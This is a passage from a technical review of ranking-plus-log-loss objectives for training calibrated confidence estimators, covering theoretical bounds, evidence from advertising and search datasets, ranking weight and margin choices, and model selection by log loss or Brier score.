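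If the teacher ranks every pair correctly, the true probabilities have zero ranking loss. If the teacher makes mistakes, Lyu and colleagues prove that the expected ranking loss at the true probabilities exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times √ε, where ε is an upper bound on the teacher's mean squared error. Cutting ε to a quarter therefore halves the limit on the excess loss. The ranking loss also doesn't penalize many wrong probabilities, so training still needs log loss.

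The practical evidence for this version is weak. Lyu and colleagues tested it only on simulated auctions, where it beat ordinary log loss on the total value of the advertisements shown. They left it out of their experiments on real advertising data because the hinge is not smooth, which they thought made it unsuitable for complex networks. The teacher-based version they tested on real data used a logistic loss, which the calibration result does not cover.

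### Choices when training a confidence estimator

For pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the logistic loss on log-odds has the best theoretical support. In practice, Lin and colleagues found that calibration improved, while Srey and colleagues found that it was unstable. The compatible loss and JRC have stronger evidence from several datasets, but those datasets come from search and advertising. A developer could apply either method to a batch of graded answers, but would need to test whether it helps with confidence estimation.

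If the loss uses a margin on probabilities, a small margin is safer for pairs with a fixed direction. This advice is based on theory, not on experiments that vary only the margin. The teacher-based loss has no margin to choose.

The best ranking weight depends on the loss. A small weight limits the damage when the losses conflict, but a larger one can improve calibration when they agree. On Taobao, for example, JRC's ECE generally fell as the ranking weight increased, although ranking was worse at the extreme weights. Sheng and colleagues weighted the ranking loss at 0.01 times the log loss on Avazu but equally on Taobao, so developers need to tune the weight for each dataset.

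The strongest evidence, from Alberge and colleagues' survival benchmark, concerns the choice of tuning measure. Developers who need probabilities should select models by log loss or Brier score on validation data, not by a ranking measure. If they plan to recalibrate, they should recalibrate every candidate before comparing them. Otherwise they may reject a model for errors that recalibration would have removed. They should run the final check on fresh data and include the signed calibration gap for each group that the system can identify in advance.
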